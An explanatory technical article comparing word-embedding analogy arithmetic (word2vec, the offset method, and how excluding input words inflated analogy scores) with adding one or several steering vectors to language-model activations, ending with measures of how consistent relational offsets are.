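# Adding Several Steering Vectors: Lessons from the Failures of Word Embedding Analogies

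## Word vectors, steering vectors and what is added in each case

Word embeddings and steering vectors both rest on the idea that a direction in a space of numbers can represent a meaning, and that adding directions combines their meanings. A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. A steering vector is also a list of numbers, but it represents a behaviour or trait, such as caution or humour. Developers add it to a language model's internal state while the model runs, which makes the trait more or less likely to appear in the text. Word embeddings became famous in 2013 for sums such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Ten years later, researchers began to steer language models with similar arithmetic, and they now add several vectors at once in the hope of getting several traits together. In the meantime, other researchers had found that a good part of the word sums'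 apparent success came from how people scored them, which is a reason to check the newer sums carefully.

### Words as lists of numbers

The numbers in a word's embedding are computed from the words that appear near it in text. Coffee and tea appear near the same words, so they should have similar vectors. The underlying idea is that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis.

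The best-known way of learning such vectors is word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, presented as a pair of small, fast networks. One of the two, skip-gram, takes a single word from a sentence and predicts the words around it. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the rule for the prediction. Each word has a vector v for its role as the given word and a second vector u for its role as a neighbour, and the probability of finding neighbour o near word i is

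p(o | i) = exp(u_o · v_i) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_i)

The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities total 1. Training adjusts the numbers until the words that actually appear nearby get high probabilities, and it uses no explicit information about concepts such as plurals or capital cities.

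To compare two word vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Take v = (1, 2) and w = (2, 1). The dot product is 4, each vector has length √5, and the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Doubling v to (2, 4) leaves the answer at 0.8, because cosine ignores length and looks only at direction. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

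### The offset method and the claim of 2013

An analogy question has the form a : a* :: b : ?, as in man : woman :: king : ?, where the expected answer is queen. The offset method (also known as 3CosAdd) takes the difference a* − a, adds it to b, and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. In the notation of Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the answer is

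x* = argmax over x′ of cos(x′, a* − a + b)

where x′ runs through the vocabulary. The difference a* − a is the offset, and it is supposed to capture the relation between the two words.

In a made-up space with two coordinates, royalty and maleness, man could be at (0, 1), woman at (0, −1), king at (1, 1) and queen at (1, −1). The offset woman − man is then (0, −2), and adding it to king gives (1, −1), which is exactly queen. Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled coordinates, and the sum almost never lands exactly on a word, which is why analogy methods search for the nearest one.

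*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) proposed the method and claimed that all pairs of words that share a relation differ by the same offset. For example, apple minus apples should roughly equal both car minus cars and family minus families. The paper added that a single word can take part in several relations at once, so king could have one offset leading to queen and another leading to kings. This point got far less attention than the king-to-queen example, but it is the most relevant to adding several vectors.

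The first scores were good for their time but low. On 8,000 grammatical questions (good is to better as rough is to what?), the largest vectors, with 1,600 coordinates, got 39.6% right. They did much better on verbs (62.2%) than on adjectives (23.9%). Guessing gets a small fraction of a percent, and the best vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method, got 16.5%. To test meaning, Mikolov and colleagues used a public contest task in which a system ranks word pairs by how well they exemplify a relation, such as how well dish : bowl exemplifies the relation in clothing : shirt. The vectors' rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.275, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system. This is still a weak correlation, far from showing that any relation of meaning is a constant.

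The word2vec work reported higher scores on a larger test, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. Only exact matches counted as correct, so a synonym was a mistake. Skip-gram vectors with 300 coordinates, trained on 783 million words, scored 53.3%. With 1,000 coordinates and 6 billion words, the score rose to 65.6%. The search for each answer excluded the three words in the question, which later turned out to matter a great deal. The published examples include some mistakes, such as giving tapas as France's counterpart to Japan's sushi.

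Two smaller findings from the same year matter more for steering than the headline scores. One is that a relation gets clearer with more examples. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten word pairs instead of using one, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points.

Plain sums of word vectors, with nothing subtracted, also sometimes work. In their follow-up paper on phrases, Mikolov and colleagues reported that Czech + currency is nearest to koruna, and Vietnam + capital is nearest to Hanoi. Such a sum is more like asking a model for two traits at once than any analogy is. But the evidence was a table of five examples with no accuracy figure, and in one of them Russian + river was nearest to Moscow, with the Volga second.

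### From words to activations

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a long series of layers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, which is essentially a word embedding. Braun (2026) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that each layer then reworks the vector using the surrounding text, so the same word ends up with different vectors in different sentences. An embedding of the 2013 kind, by contrast, gives "bank" the same vector whether the text is about a river or a high street.

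The running vector that the layers rework is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ in a form that comes down to

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h is the residual stream, attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block that transforms each position on its own. For simplicity, the formula omits the normalisation steps, which rescale the stream before a layer reads it. Applied layer by layer, the formula shows that the stream at any point is the starting embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text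 and starts again. Since the layers already add vectors to the stream, adding one more by hand is at least a natural thing to try.

Activation Addition (ActAdd), an early method from 2023, makes a steering vector from only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". According to the history in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), ActAdd runs both prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one set from the other. It then adds the difference back in at one token position while the model generates text. The subtraction is the same as in the word-vector offset woman − man, but it uses activations instead of word vectors.

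Its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), does the same with many pairs and takes the average:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To build a difference-in-means vector for a value such as honesty, a developer collects activations on responses that comply with the value and on responses that violate it, as described in *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering a model towards several values. The vector is the average of the first set minus the average of the second. With matched pairs, this equals the average of the differences within each pair, so the method is a larger-scale version of averaging ten word-vector offsets, as was done in 2013. Averaging helps in both cases because any single pair differs in many ways besides the intended one, and some of those incidental differences cancel out.

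Using the vector takes two further choices, the layer and the strength. The steered state is

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. A larger α pushes harder and a negative one pushes the other way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has a clean example. Its vector is the average activation on a set of "derail" items minus the average on the other items, rescaled to length 1. During generation the experimenters add αv at layer 40 at every token position, a depth that leaves half of the network still to come. The model always picks its most probable token, so any difference between two outputs comes from α alone, and a run with α = 0 serves as the control.

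For K vectors at the same layer, the obvious extension is a sum with one strength for each:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_K v_K

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rotation of the activations to replace this sum. It questions the assumption that separately extracted vectors will still work when added together, for two reasons. First, vectors for different traits have different lengths, so the longest can dominate the rest. Rescaling them all to the same length fixes this. Second, even after rescaling, the directions overlap or oppose one another, so the right strength for one trait depends on the strengths of the others.

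### A direction that keeps its meaning

Both kinds of arithmetic work only if a concept is a direction and that direction keeps its meaning wherever it is added. Adding woman − man must have the same effect on king as on uncle, and a caution vector must have the same effect in a cooking question as in a medical one. This assumption is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts are directions and every activation is roughly a weighted sum of them, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. Braun calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformers but grants that many concepts behave well enough over a useful range.

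Adding a second steering vector relies more than adding the first on the assumption that a vector means the same thing wherever it is added. The first vector is added to h, a state that the network produced itself. The second is in effect added to h + α₁v₁, which the network may never produce on its own. A constant offset, in the sense used for word vectors in 2013, would satisfy this assumption because it does not depend on the starting point.

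Even a direction that keeps its meaning may carry other meanings too. Moving along one direction leaves the projection on another unchanged if the two are perpendicular, but the linear representation hypothesis doesn't guarantee that they are, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out. Models seem to represent many features in overlapping parts of the same space, and a vector computed from a limited set of examples can also capture other differences between the two groups of examples. If the cautious examples are also longer, the caution vector partly represents length. Braun cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In the extreme case, two values have nearly the same vector, with a cosine close to 1, and *VIAS* notes that no choice of strengths will then produce a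 new direction.

A trait also may not have a single direction of its own. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of training prompt, using 36 datasets on the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well, so the kind of prompt hardly matters when adding a single vector. It may matter when adding two, because vectors that work equally well on their own can stand at different angles to a third, and their individual performance doesn't show which of them will combine well with it.

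### Nearest word against running text

The main difference between the two cases is what happens after the addition. An analogy ends with a lookup, which returns the word nearest to the sum. The sum can be far from "queen" and still count as correct, as long as every other word is further away. The lookup also ignores the sum's length, so nobody has to choose a strength.

After a steering vector is added, the remaining layers process the modified state into probabilities for the next token, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) puts it. Many of their operations are nonlinear, so the response to two inputs together need not be the sum of the responses to each. The final step of a transformer resembles a lookup, since it scores the last state against every token in the vocabulary. Braun sees the difficulty in the earlier steps, because a word vector maps straight back to words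 and a vector from the middle of a network does not. The model then reads the chosen token back in as part of the text, and steering at every position adds the vector again. A small error in an analogy disappears when the search picks the nearest word, whereas a small error in a steered activation may fade in later layers or grow over a paragraph.

The length of a steering vector also matters, because too much strength degrades the text, and a steered model can display the trait but write badly. So Ghasemi and colleagues have a second language model grade each response from 0 to 10 on every target trait and from 0 to 100 on coherence, meaning whether the text still reads as sensible language. An analogy test has no coherence grade, because its answer is always a word from the vocabulary and is therefore well formed.

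A steering vector that "works alone" shifts a model's behaviour in the intended direction on average over a dataset. The same vector can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others, according to Braun's review of earlier experiments. If a developer has one vector that makes replies more cautious and another that makes them more concise, and each works on most prompts, adding both might make replies as cautious and as concise as each vector did separately. It might also produce replies in which one trait weakens or hides the other, or replies that are incoherent.

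## Excluded inputs and near neighbours in the analogy test

The offset method gets an analogy right if the expected word, b*, is the nearest allowed word to the sum a* − a + b. Input exclusion is the rule that a, a* and b can't be answers. This rule accounts for much of the method's success, because it lets the method return the right word even when the offset doesn't help. The rule looks harmless because nobody would answer "king" to the question "man is to woman as king is to what?"

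### How a useless offset gets the right answer

Take a made-up space with three coordinates and only four words:

a = (0, 1, 0)

a* = (0, 1, 0.3)

b = (1, 0, 0)

b* = (1, 0.4, 0)

The offset a* − a is (0, 0, 0.3) and the offset b* − b is (0, 0.4, 0). They are perpendicular, so the first does not help predict the second. The method still adds the first offset to b, which gives (1, 0, 0.3), and compares this sum with every word.

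| Word | Cosine with the sum | Allowed as an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.96 | No |
| b* | 0.89 | Yes |
| a* | 0.08 | No |
| a | 0.00 | No |

The nearest word is b, the method's starting point. Exclusion removes b, so b* moves up to first place and counts as correct. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it would give b* the same 0.89. In a real vocabulary, b* also has to rank above all the other words near b, but for some kinds of word pair it usually does.

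The algebra shows where the score comes from. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the method is equivalent to finding the word with the best combination of three similarities. If all word vectors have length 1, the method ranks each candidate x′ by

cos(x′, a*) − cos(x′, a) + cos(x′, b)

For b* in the toy case, this comes to 0.356 − 0.371 + 0.928 = 0.913. Nearly all of that score comes from the last term, the similarity to b. The first two terms, the only ones that involve the relation, add up to −0.015. The word b itself scores 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, because it is perfectly similar to itself. Any other word is less similar to b, so it can outscore b only if the first two terms make up the difference.

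Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out how much it has to make up. For vectors of length 1, b* beats b only if

(a* − a) · (b* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The left side measures how well the two offsets agree, and the right side measures how far b* is from b. If the offsets are equally long, the condition reduces to a cosine above 0.5 between them, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. Real offsets for the same relation mostly point in broadly similar directions, but on average they don't agree closely enough to bring the result nearer to b* than to b. Fournier and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion that the offsets fail just because they are too short. So a relation could fail the test without exclusion even if it has a real direction in the space, and could pass the test with exclusion even if it has none.

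### Baselines that leave out the offset

Linzen measured how much of the score nearby words alone could explain. The experiment used word2vec skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and web text, and the large Google analogy test set from the original word2vec work. Each baseline replaced the sum with something simpler but kept the exclusion rule.

| Method | Returns the allowed word nearest to | What it knows about the relation |
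|---|---|---|
| ADD (the offset method) | a* − a + b | The offset |
| IGNORE-A | a* + b | Only a* |
| ONLY-B | b | Nothing |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | b − (a* − a) | The offset, applied backwards |

ONLY-B gives the score that the offset must exceed, so it corresponds to the run with α = 0 in a steering experiment.

Linzen also ran the offset method as the formula defines it, allowing any word as the answer. The search returned b in 93% of cases and a* in 5%. All other words, including the correct answer, made up the remaining 2%.

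With exclusion restored, the offset method got .60 of the questions right overall, compared with .24 for ONLY-B and .31 for IGNORE-A. It beat the baselines in every category, so the offset does help, but its lead varied widely. For plurals (banana : bananas), ONLY-B scored .70 with no offset, and ADD-OPPOSITE scored .45 with the offset reversed. Starting at a singular noun and moving away from the plural direction still finds the plural nearly half the time, because few other words are as close to the singular. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) puts the gain from using the real offset on plurals at only 10%. Superlatives (bad : worst) are stronger evidence for the offset, since the baselines did poorly on them.

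The baselines can also change which embedding looks best. Linzen compared three sets of vectors that differed in how many neighbouring words were used in training. Vectors trained on two words on either side had the lowest accuracy, .53, but ONLY-B scored just .11 on them. Vectors trained on ten words on either side had an accuracy of .58, and ONLY-B scored .25. The ten-word vectors do better on the usual score, but the two-word vectors give more evidence of consistent offsets.

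Linzen also reversed each question. For example, Chicago : Illinois :: Sacramento : ? becomes Illinois : Chicago :: California : ?, and the expected answer changes from California to Sacramento. Accuracy fell by .11 on average, and from .69 to .17 for US cities. A method that measured only how parallel the two offsets are would have scored the same in both directions, because reversal flips the sign of both offsets and leaves them exactly as parallel as before.

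Many of the cities share a state, which partly explains the result for cities. Their offsets can't all be equal, and when a question starts from California, the offset method has to pick out one city among many. This doesn't explain why accuracy on common capitals fell from .90 to .53, since a country normally has one capital. The neighbourhoods probably differ. Greece may well be the closest country to Athens even if Athens isn't the closest word to Greece. Across categories, changes in the offset method's accuracy correlated at .72 with changes in the accuracy of ONLY-B, a baseline that never uses the offset, which supports this kind of explanation.

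One defence of excluding the input words is that people follow the same rule when they solve analogies. Linzen accepts this but points out that programmers have then built knowledge about puzzles into the solver. This improves the solver but makes its success weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

If exclusion mostly promotes a near neighbour of b, the method should work best when b* is such a neighbour. Rogers and colleagues tested this on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which covers 40 relations of four types. Inflections include student : students, and derivations include mad : madness. Encyclopedic relations are facts about the world, such as Athens : Greece, and lexicographic relations are the kind found in a thesaurus, such as sofa : couch.

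They sorted the questions by the cosine between b and b* and computed the accuracy for each band, with exclusion on. With GloVe vectors (a widely used alternative to word2vec), the results were:

| Cosine between b and b* | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 13.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15.9% | 17.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.1% | 85.5% |

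With word2vec vectors, accuracy also rose, from 1.3% to 83.5% over the same range. Combining the shares and accuracies for all the GloVe bands shows that pairs with a cosine of at least 0.6 made up less than a quarter of the questions but about 60% of the correct answers.

Closeness also helps explain why some types of relation look easy. The offset method got 59.5% on inflections, 26.3% on encyclopedic relations, 10.2% on lexicographic relations and 8.2% on derivations. (The paper's main text misprints three of these figures as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, but the appendix gives them correctly.) Men and women both sit, sleep and drink, so "man" and "woman" appear in similar sentences and get similar vectors. "Happy" and "happiness" are different parts of speech and appear among different words, so their vectors are further apart.

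These results are correlations, so they don't isolate the effect of closeness. Fournier and colleagues found that relations with closer pairs also tend to have more consistent offsets, which may explain some of the rise in accuracy. They also repeat Levy and Goldberg's point that closeness is partly legitimate. If being a capital is the main difference between Paris and France, the two words should otherwise be alike. But two words can be alike for many other reasons, and the score doesn't distinguish between those reasons.

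Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the density of the neighbourhood around b*, which they measured by the similarity of b* to its fifth-nearest word. They call the result counter-intuitive. One would expect a crowded region to make the right word harder to pick out, and Linzen's explanation for the success of ADD-OPPOSITE relies on b having few neighbours. One possible reason for the result is that words such as follow, follows, following and followed lie close together, so the right answer is often close by in a dense neighbourhood.

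Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, measured the contributions of closeness and the offset in bits. The analogy test is treated as a guessing game with two hints, that the answer is near b and that it lies in the direction a* − a from b. Identifying one word in a vocabulary of 400,000 takes 18.6 bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The method uses the correct word's rank in the list of nearest words to estimate how many candidates remain after a hint. On the Google set, the closeness hint provided about 15.3 bits on average and the offset only about 1.8.

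For nationality adjectives such as Albania : Albanian, closeness reduced 400,000 candidates to about four, and the offset reduced those to about two. Estimated accuracy still rose from 29.5% to 68.8%, because halving a very short list greatly improves the chance of a hit. Montalvão concludes that accuracy exaggerates the role of the offset. That is fair in terms of information, but someone who needs the exact word needs the last bit as much as the first. The offset also contributed far more in some categories than in others. It supplied 0.5 bits for plurals and 5.1 bits for superlatives, where it raised accuracy from 1.3% to 46.6%. For the lexicographic relations in BATS it supplied −1.0 bits, so using the offset doubled the number of candidates compared with just looking near b.

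*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021), a study of the theory behind the offset method, had already noted that consistent directions play only a small role in the method's success. It adds that a mathematical proof that the method should work may therefore explain a side effect of the test.

### Scores without exclusion

Scoring the same vectors with and without exclusion shows directly what exclusion contributes. Fournier and colleagues did this for six embeddings on BATS. The table shows four of them, with the normal score first and the score with all words allowed second.

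| Embedding | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .686 / .099 | .158 / .005 | .198 / .203 | .063 / .006 |
| GloVe | .645 / .224 | .167 / .022 | .281 / .122 | .080 / .008 |
| BERT tokens | .568 / .018 | .288 / .229 | .041 / .073 | .002 / .015 |
| GPT-2 tokens | .119 / .019 | .359 / .248 | .014 / .050 | .003 / .011 |

The rows for BERT and GPT-2, which are transformers, use the vector that each model looks up for a token before any layer has changed it. For word2vec, accuracy on inflections falls from .686 to .099, so about six in seven of the correct answers depended on the rule. The two transformers keep much more of their accuracy on derivations, although their normal scores are modest. Word2vec's accuracy on encyclopedic relations doesn't fall at all, more because of the questions than the offsets.

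When scores collapse, the right word usually still ranks near the top. With GloVe vectors and no exclusion, Rogers and colleagues got 10.5% on inflections when only the nearest word counted, but 72.2% when the right word could be anywhere in the top three. In most of these questions, exclusion removes one or two words ranked above the right one. A high rank doesn't prove that the offset worked, since a near neighbour of b would rank high anyway.

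Levy and Goldberg's alternative to the offset method relies less on the exclusion rule. It multiplies a candidate's similarities to a* and b and divides by its similarity to a, which keeps a single large similarity, such as b's similarity to itself, from dominating the score. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, ran both methods on the Google set, averaging over categories. Without exclusion, the offset method dropped from .71 to .21 and the multiplying method from .73 to .45. This large difference doesn't show up in the usual test, which excludes the input words.

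The same thing happens with whole sentences. In *Sentence Analogies*, Zhu and de Melo (2020) put words from the Google set into sentence templates, such as "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan", and applied the offset method to vectors for the sentences. Averages of GloVe word vectors scored .819 when the input sentences were excluded as answers and .409 when they were allowed. Vectors made by combining the final-layer activations of the smaller of two BERT models fell from .647 to .154. Zhu and de Melo suspect that the first two sentences usually differ so little that the method does little more than look for a sentence similar to the third. If they are right, the method fails here for the same reason it fails with single words, even on vectors from a transformer's final layer.

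### Right answers that the rule forbids

Exclusion can also lower a score, because the correct answer is sometimes one of the input words. In snow : white :: sugar : ?, the answer is white, which is excluded. Rogers and colleagues found this problem in several BATS categories, including the languages of countries, the colours of things, animals' young and animals' shelters.

Excluding the input words causes a sudden drop in accuracy when a* and b* are very similar. For word2vec vectors, accuracy was 64.5% when the cosine between a* and b* was between 0.8 and 0.9, and 12.5% when it was above 0.9. Few questions fall in either band, but the reason for the drop is clear enough. When a* and b* are the same word, their cosine is 1 and the method can't return the right answer because a* is excluded.

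This probably explains why word2vec's encyclopedic score was .198 with the input words excluded and .203 with them allowed. When they are allowed, the method misses some answers because it returns b instead, but it gains others because an input word is sometimes correct. For Bolivia : Spanish :: Peru : ?, it can score a point by returning "Spanish". The nearly unchanged score therefore isn't a sign that encyclopedic offsets are especially good, since the method can earn points by copying an input when inputs are allowed and by finding a near neighbour when they are excluded.

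A sensible analogy can also use the same word twice when two forms or meanings share a spelling, and therefore a vector. This happens with the present and past tense of "split", and with Singapore the country and Singapore the capital. Nissim and colleagues also mention ordered series, in which silver is to gold as bronze is to silver.

The best-known damage came from questions about gender. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) reported the analogy in its title as evidence of sexism in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, along with "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". Examples like these became standard illustrations of bias in AI. Nissim and colleagues repeated three such questions with the offset method, once with the rule and once without:

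| Question | With exclusion | Without exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The unbiased answer to the first question is presumably "doctor", but the standard code can't return it. The code has to return another word whatever the vectors contain, and the words near "doctor" are mostly other medical jobs. An answer of "nurse" is therefore poor evidence that the vectors represent women as less suited to being doctors.

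Getting "doctor" without exclusion doesn't prove that the vectors are fair either. The sum is woman − man + doctor, the same as for man : woman :: doctor : ?, so "doctor" is b. Without exclusion the search returns b for most questions, so it would probably return "doctor" from biased vectors too. Nissim and colleagues say that word embeddings do contain human biases, but that analogies are a bad way to measure them.

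Nissim and colleagues found that other technical choices also matter. The 2016 paper used a separate formula, which accepts only pairs of words within a set distance of each other, and limited the vocabulary to the 50,000 most frequent words. This excluded "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th. Varying the distance limit and the vocabulary size changed the formula's answer to the doctor question, with results including doctors, nurse, midwife, gynecologist and woman. Researchers' choices about which answers to report can distort the results further. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias with a first version in which the questions were accidentally reversed. The researchers still found examples that seemed to support their hypothesis, because they looked down the list of answers instead of taking the top one.

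### Easy relations and unequal categories

An average over all questions can be misleading even when the score for each relation is accurate. The Google set has 14 categories of very unequal size. Because the set combines each word pair with the other pairs in its category, a category with twice as many pairs can have about four times as many questions. The category for all capitals has 4,524 questions and the gender category, which includes king and queen, has 506, so capitals count about nine times as much as gender in the average.

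A second, smaller category also asks about capitals. Together the two make up 57% of the questions about meaning, as Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) note in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. Suppose an embedding gets 90% on both capital categories and 40% on the other three categories about meaning. The same vectors would average 68% over questions, 60% if each category counts equally, and 52.5% if the two capital categories, which test the same relation, count as one.

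Such differences between categories are realistic. Gladkova and colleagues found only one earlier study that reported scores for each Google category separately, and those scores ranged from 10.5% to 99.4%.

BATS is designed to correct the imbalance by giving all relations equal weight. It has ten relations of each of the four types, with 50 word pairs per relation. The grammatical relations exclude words that belong to more than one part of speech, such as "walks", which can be a noun or a verb. Some questions have several acceptable answers. For example, both "mammal" and "canine" are correct for the kind of animal a dog is.

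The same GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS, where only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20%. The gap means that the Google set contained an unusually favourable selection of relations, and that it should never have been used to support a claim about relations in general. It doesn't mean that BATS is a purer test of offsets, since both tests use the same sum, nearest-word search and exclusion rule.

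The mistakes on BATS also show how strongly the search favours near neighbours. Given cherry : red :: potato : ?, another kind of embedding that Gladkova and colleagues tested tended to produce "potatoes". They suggest that the search should also exclude other grammatical forms of the input words. This would raise the scores and be a sensible improvement for some purposes, but it would be another rule that removes wrong answers without making the offset more accurate.

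Linzen proposed publishing the ONLY-B score, and possibly IGNORE-A, next to every result so that readers could see how much the offset adds for each relation. The offset method is still in use. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) applies it to BATS to compare older word embeddings with those from large language models, and reports the results by category.

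## How far offsets for the same relation agree

The offset method mostly finds near neighbours of b, so its score is poor evidence either way about whether word pairs with the same relation have similar offsets. Fournier and colleagues point out that critics of word analogies had often conflated whether the test measures offsets properly with whether the offsets have any regularity to measure. The test does not measure them properly. To find out whether the offsets are regular, Fournier and colleagues broke the score into its components and then measured the offsets directly.

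### What the score is made of

Write o_a for the offset a* − a, and o_b for b* − b. The method's score for the right answer is the cosine between b + o_a and b*. Leaving aside the lengths in the denominator, this is the dot product

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · b*

Since b* equals b + o_b, the last term splits in two:

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

Here b · b* measures how close the right answer is to b, and o_a · o_b measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test was meant to measure. The remaining term, o_a · b, compares the offset with the starting word. It is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't affect which word is chosen.

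Fournier and colleagues computed the three terms for BATS with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The closeness term b · b* was the largest. The agreement term o_a · o_b was positive for every relation but almost always smaller. The distribution of cosines that Rogers and colleagues published for word2vec implies an average of about .47 between b and b*. For vectors of length 1, the squared length of an offset is therefore about 2 − 2 × .47, or 1.06. The average cosine between two offsets for the same relation is about .17, so the agreement term is about .17 × 1.06, or .18. By this rough estimate, closeness contributes two to three times as much as agreement.

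A search can also use agreement alone, by choosing the word x for which x − b is most nearly parallel to a* − a. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tried this on BATS with skip-gram vectors. This method got 14.9% of inflections and 0.8% of derivations right, compared with 61.0% and 11.2% for the offset method. The low scores are evidence against parallel offsets, but the offsets could still have something in common, because the right word had to score higher than about 300,000 others and a mild regularity isn't enough for that. It would be fairer to test whether offsets for the same relation agree more than they would by chance.

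### Whether the offsets are too short

When the search returns b, the obvious explanation is that adding the offset barely moves b. In *The word analogy testing caveat*, Schluter (2018) ran the Google test on GloVe vectors and allowed the input words as answers. The search returned an input word between 15% and 60% of the time, and in 99% of those cases it was b. Schluter concluded that the two words of a pair are often so close that subtracting one from the other gives a vector close to zero. Rogers and colleagues also thought the offset had very little effect on b.

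Fournier and colleagues reply that offsets have similar lengths, so o_a should be long enough to get from b to b*, as o_b is by definition. They calculate that a typical offset is about as long as a word vector. The cosines that Rogers and colleagues published give similar lengths. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so the word2vec average of .47 gives an offset about 1.03 long. For GloVe, the average is about .42 and the length 1.08. Even a pair with a cosine of .8 has an offset .63 long, and only 1.5% of the word2vec questions involve closer pairs.

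A long offset can still leave b as the nearest word if it points in the wrong direction. With the same word2vec averages, if the offset is perpendicular to b, the sum b + o_a has a cosine of .70 with b and only .45 with b*. The offset turns the vector by about 46 degrees without bringing it close to the right answer. It doesn't bring it close to any other word either, because the search would then have returned that word instead of b. Fournier and colleagues describe the offset as moving b in a direction far from every word in the vocabulary.

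The dispute matters in practice because a short offset would be easy to fix by multiplying it by a larger number. On the same averages, tripling the offset would bring b* level with b. But a* would then score higher than both, since no word is more in line with the offset than the one it leads to. The obstacle is the angle between the two offsets, which is about 80 degrees (an average cosine of .17), well over the limit of 60.

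Researchers usually rescale all word vectors to length 1 before an analogy test, and Schluter objects that this distorts the space. The GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates have an average length of about 5. The effect of rescaling them depends on whether the test allows the input words as answers. Without rescaling, accuracy on the Google set fell from 71.9% to 65.3% when input words were excluded, but rose from 19.4% to 25.9% when they were allowed.

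### Similar directions and matched pairs

The simplest measure of agreement is the average cosine between offsets, which Fournier and colleagues call the offset concentration score. With N word pairs and every offset rescaled to length 1, it is

OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) o_i · o_j

A score of 1 means that all the offsets are parallel, and 0 means that on average they are perpendicular.

A positive score alone is not evidence of a relation. Training puts words that appear in similar contexts close together, so countries end up in one region and capitals in another. Any offset from the first region to the second will then point in roughly the same direction, even if it pairs a country with the wrong capital. Schluter imagines swapping the vectors for "Dane" and "Frenchman" and leaving everything else in place. Words for nationalities would still be close together and far from words for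 languages, but the analogies between nationalities and languages would no longer work. Nothing in the training rules out this arrangement.

Offsets from country to capital can be nearly parallel without being strong evidence for a "capital of" direction. In a made-up two-dimensional space, let France be at (0, 1), China at (0, −1), Paris at (10, −1) and Beijing at (10, 1). The two offsets from country to capital are (10, −2) and (10, 2), with a cosine of .92. If we wrongly pair France with Beijing and China with Paris, both offsets are (10, 0), and the cosine rises to 1. Adding the France-to-Paris offset to China gives (10, −3), which is closer to Paris than to Beijing.

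The pairing consistency score (PCS) tests for this. Fournier and colleagues keep the starting words of a relation in place and randomly reassign the end words, avoiding the true pairs. The PCS is the probability that the cosine between two true offsets is higher than the cosine between two shuffled ones, averaged over 50 shuffles. (This is the area under the ROC curve.) A score of 1 means that the true offsets are always more parallel than the shuffled ones, .5 means that the pairing makes no difference, and the toy example above would score 0. Because the shuffled pairs use the same words, in the same two regions, only the pairing can raise the score above .5.

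### Scores for real and mismatched pairs

The table lists concentration, then consistency, for word2vec on BATS. The mismatched rows pair the starting words of one relation with the end words of another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs.

| Word pairs | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | .295 / .851 | .156 / .679 | .198 / .559 | .031 / .539 |
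| Shuffled within the relation | .111 / .500 | .088 / .500 | .170 / .500 | .015 / .500 |
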